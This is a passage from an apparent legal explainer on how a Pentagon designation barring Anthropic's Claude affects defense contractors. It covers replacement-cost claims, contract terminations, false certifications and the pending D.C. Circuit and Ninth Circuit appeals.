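Judges are unlikely to decide many claims for the cost of replacing Claude before 2027 because the process is slow. Suppose a prime contractor finishes the work on 1 September and submits a formal claim for $70,000 on 1 October. For a claim of that size, it can require the contracting officer to decide within 60 days, by 30 November. If the officer refuses the claim, the company has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

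The California judgment should not weaken such a claim. If a contracting officer told a company in March to remove Claude, citing only Section 3252, the company still did extra work on the officer's instructions. The government benefited from that work, and the unlawfulness of the instruction is no reason not to pay for it. But the judgment does not help a company that acted only on Hegseth's post.

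#### Disputes over termination

If the Pentagon ends a contract for its own convenience, it normally pays for the work already done and the reasonable cost of stopping. A company that has done $400,000 of work on a $1 million contract can recover roughly that amount, but not the profit it expected to make on the rest. If the Pentagon ends the contract because the company failed to perform, the company may owe the extra cost of having someone else finish the work. A contractor whose contract never validly forbade Claude would have a strong defense against termination for failure to perform.

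The company would be in a different position if the Pentagon ended the contract because it used Claude for commercial customers. That would enforce the ban that Lin set aside, which she has forbidden the government to do. But the motive would be hard to prove, because an official who ends a contract for convenience does not have to give much of a reason.

### What the appeals could change

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which requires a majority vote of the court's active judges. Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the full court is willing to overrule its own panels in such disputes, but not how many similar rulings it left in place, and appeals courts rarely grant rehearings.

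If the judges refuse, nothing changes for a company that has already removed Claude. Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and the designation would stay in force in the meantime.

If the judges agree to rehear the case, the designation would still be in force, though contractors could easily think otherwise. The court normally sets aside the panel's judgment when it grants a rehearing, but the designation does not depend on that judgment. It has remained in force since March because no court has suspended it. A contractor would still have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work until the judges suspended the designation or ruled against it.

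Even a victory for Anthropic might not end the ban immediately. Lin noted that in Hesai's case and two earlier ones, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, so it sent the designations back to the government without canceling them. If the full court decided that Anthropic should have had 30 days to respond, it could do the same. Hegseth would then repeat the process while contractors continued to follow the ban. If the judges instead agreed with Henderson about the definition, they would have much less reason to leave the designation in place.

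Canceling the order would not automatically return Claude to contractors' products. A restriction accepted in a contract remains until the contracting officer removes it, and the Pentagon may prefer the replacement model anyway. The contractor would also have to test Claude again and get it approved. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself entitle the contractor to a refund.

A court victory would also not protect a company that had lied on its certificate. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for making a false statement to the government and held that he could not defend himself by challenging the law that required the statement. Contractors that thought the ban was unlawful could refuse to sign or state their objection, but they could not safely sign a certificate they knew was false.

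The Ninth Circuit case is the government's appeal against Lin's temporary injunction. The judges paused it and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the Washington case was resolved. Counting from the September ruling, the deadline was 16 October, but the Washington case is arguably still unresolved because Anthropic has requested a rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still described the appeal as ongoing in October. The appeal may no longer matter much, because Lin's final judgment has replaced the temporary injunction.

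To reverse the final judgment, the government would need to appeal that as well, ordinarily by 26 October. The Clearinghouse's account of the case mentions no such appeal, but it is dated 19 October, a week before the deadline.

If the government appealed and won completely, the Section 3252 designation would return. A company that had already removed Claude under Section 4713 would see little change in its Pentagon work. Its civilian contracts would be at greater risk, because agencies could again enforce Trump's directive, and the company with the FDA contract might have to replace Claude there too. The ban on commercial activity is the part least likely to return, since the government has conceded that no statute supports it.

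The 12-person company would benefit most if Anthropic won fully in Washington and the company's customer then agreed in writing to the use of Claude. Its engineers could then use one coding assistant for both the radar and airline versions, and would no longer have to keep new Claude-written code out of the parts the two versions share. The company would probably keep the new fault summary, because it has already paid to build and test it.
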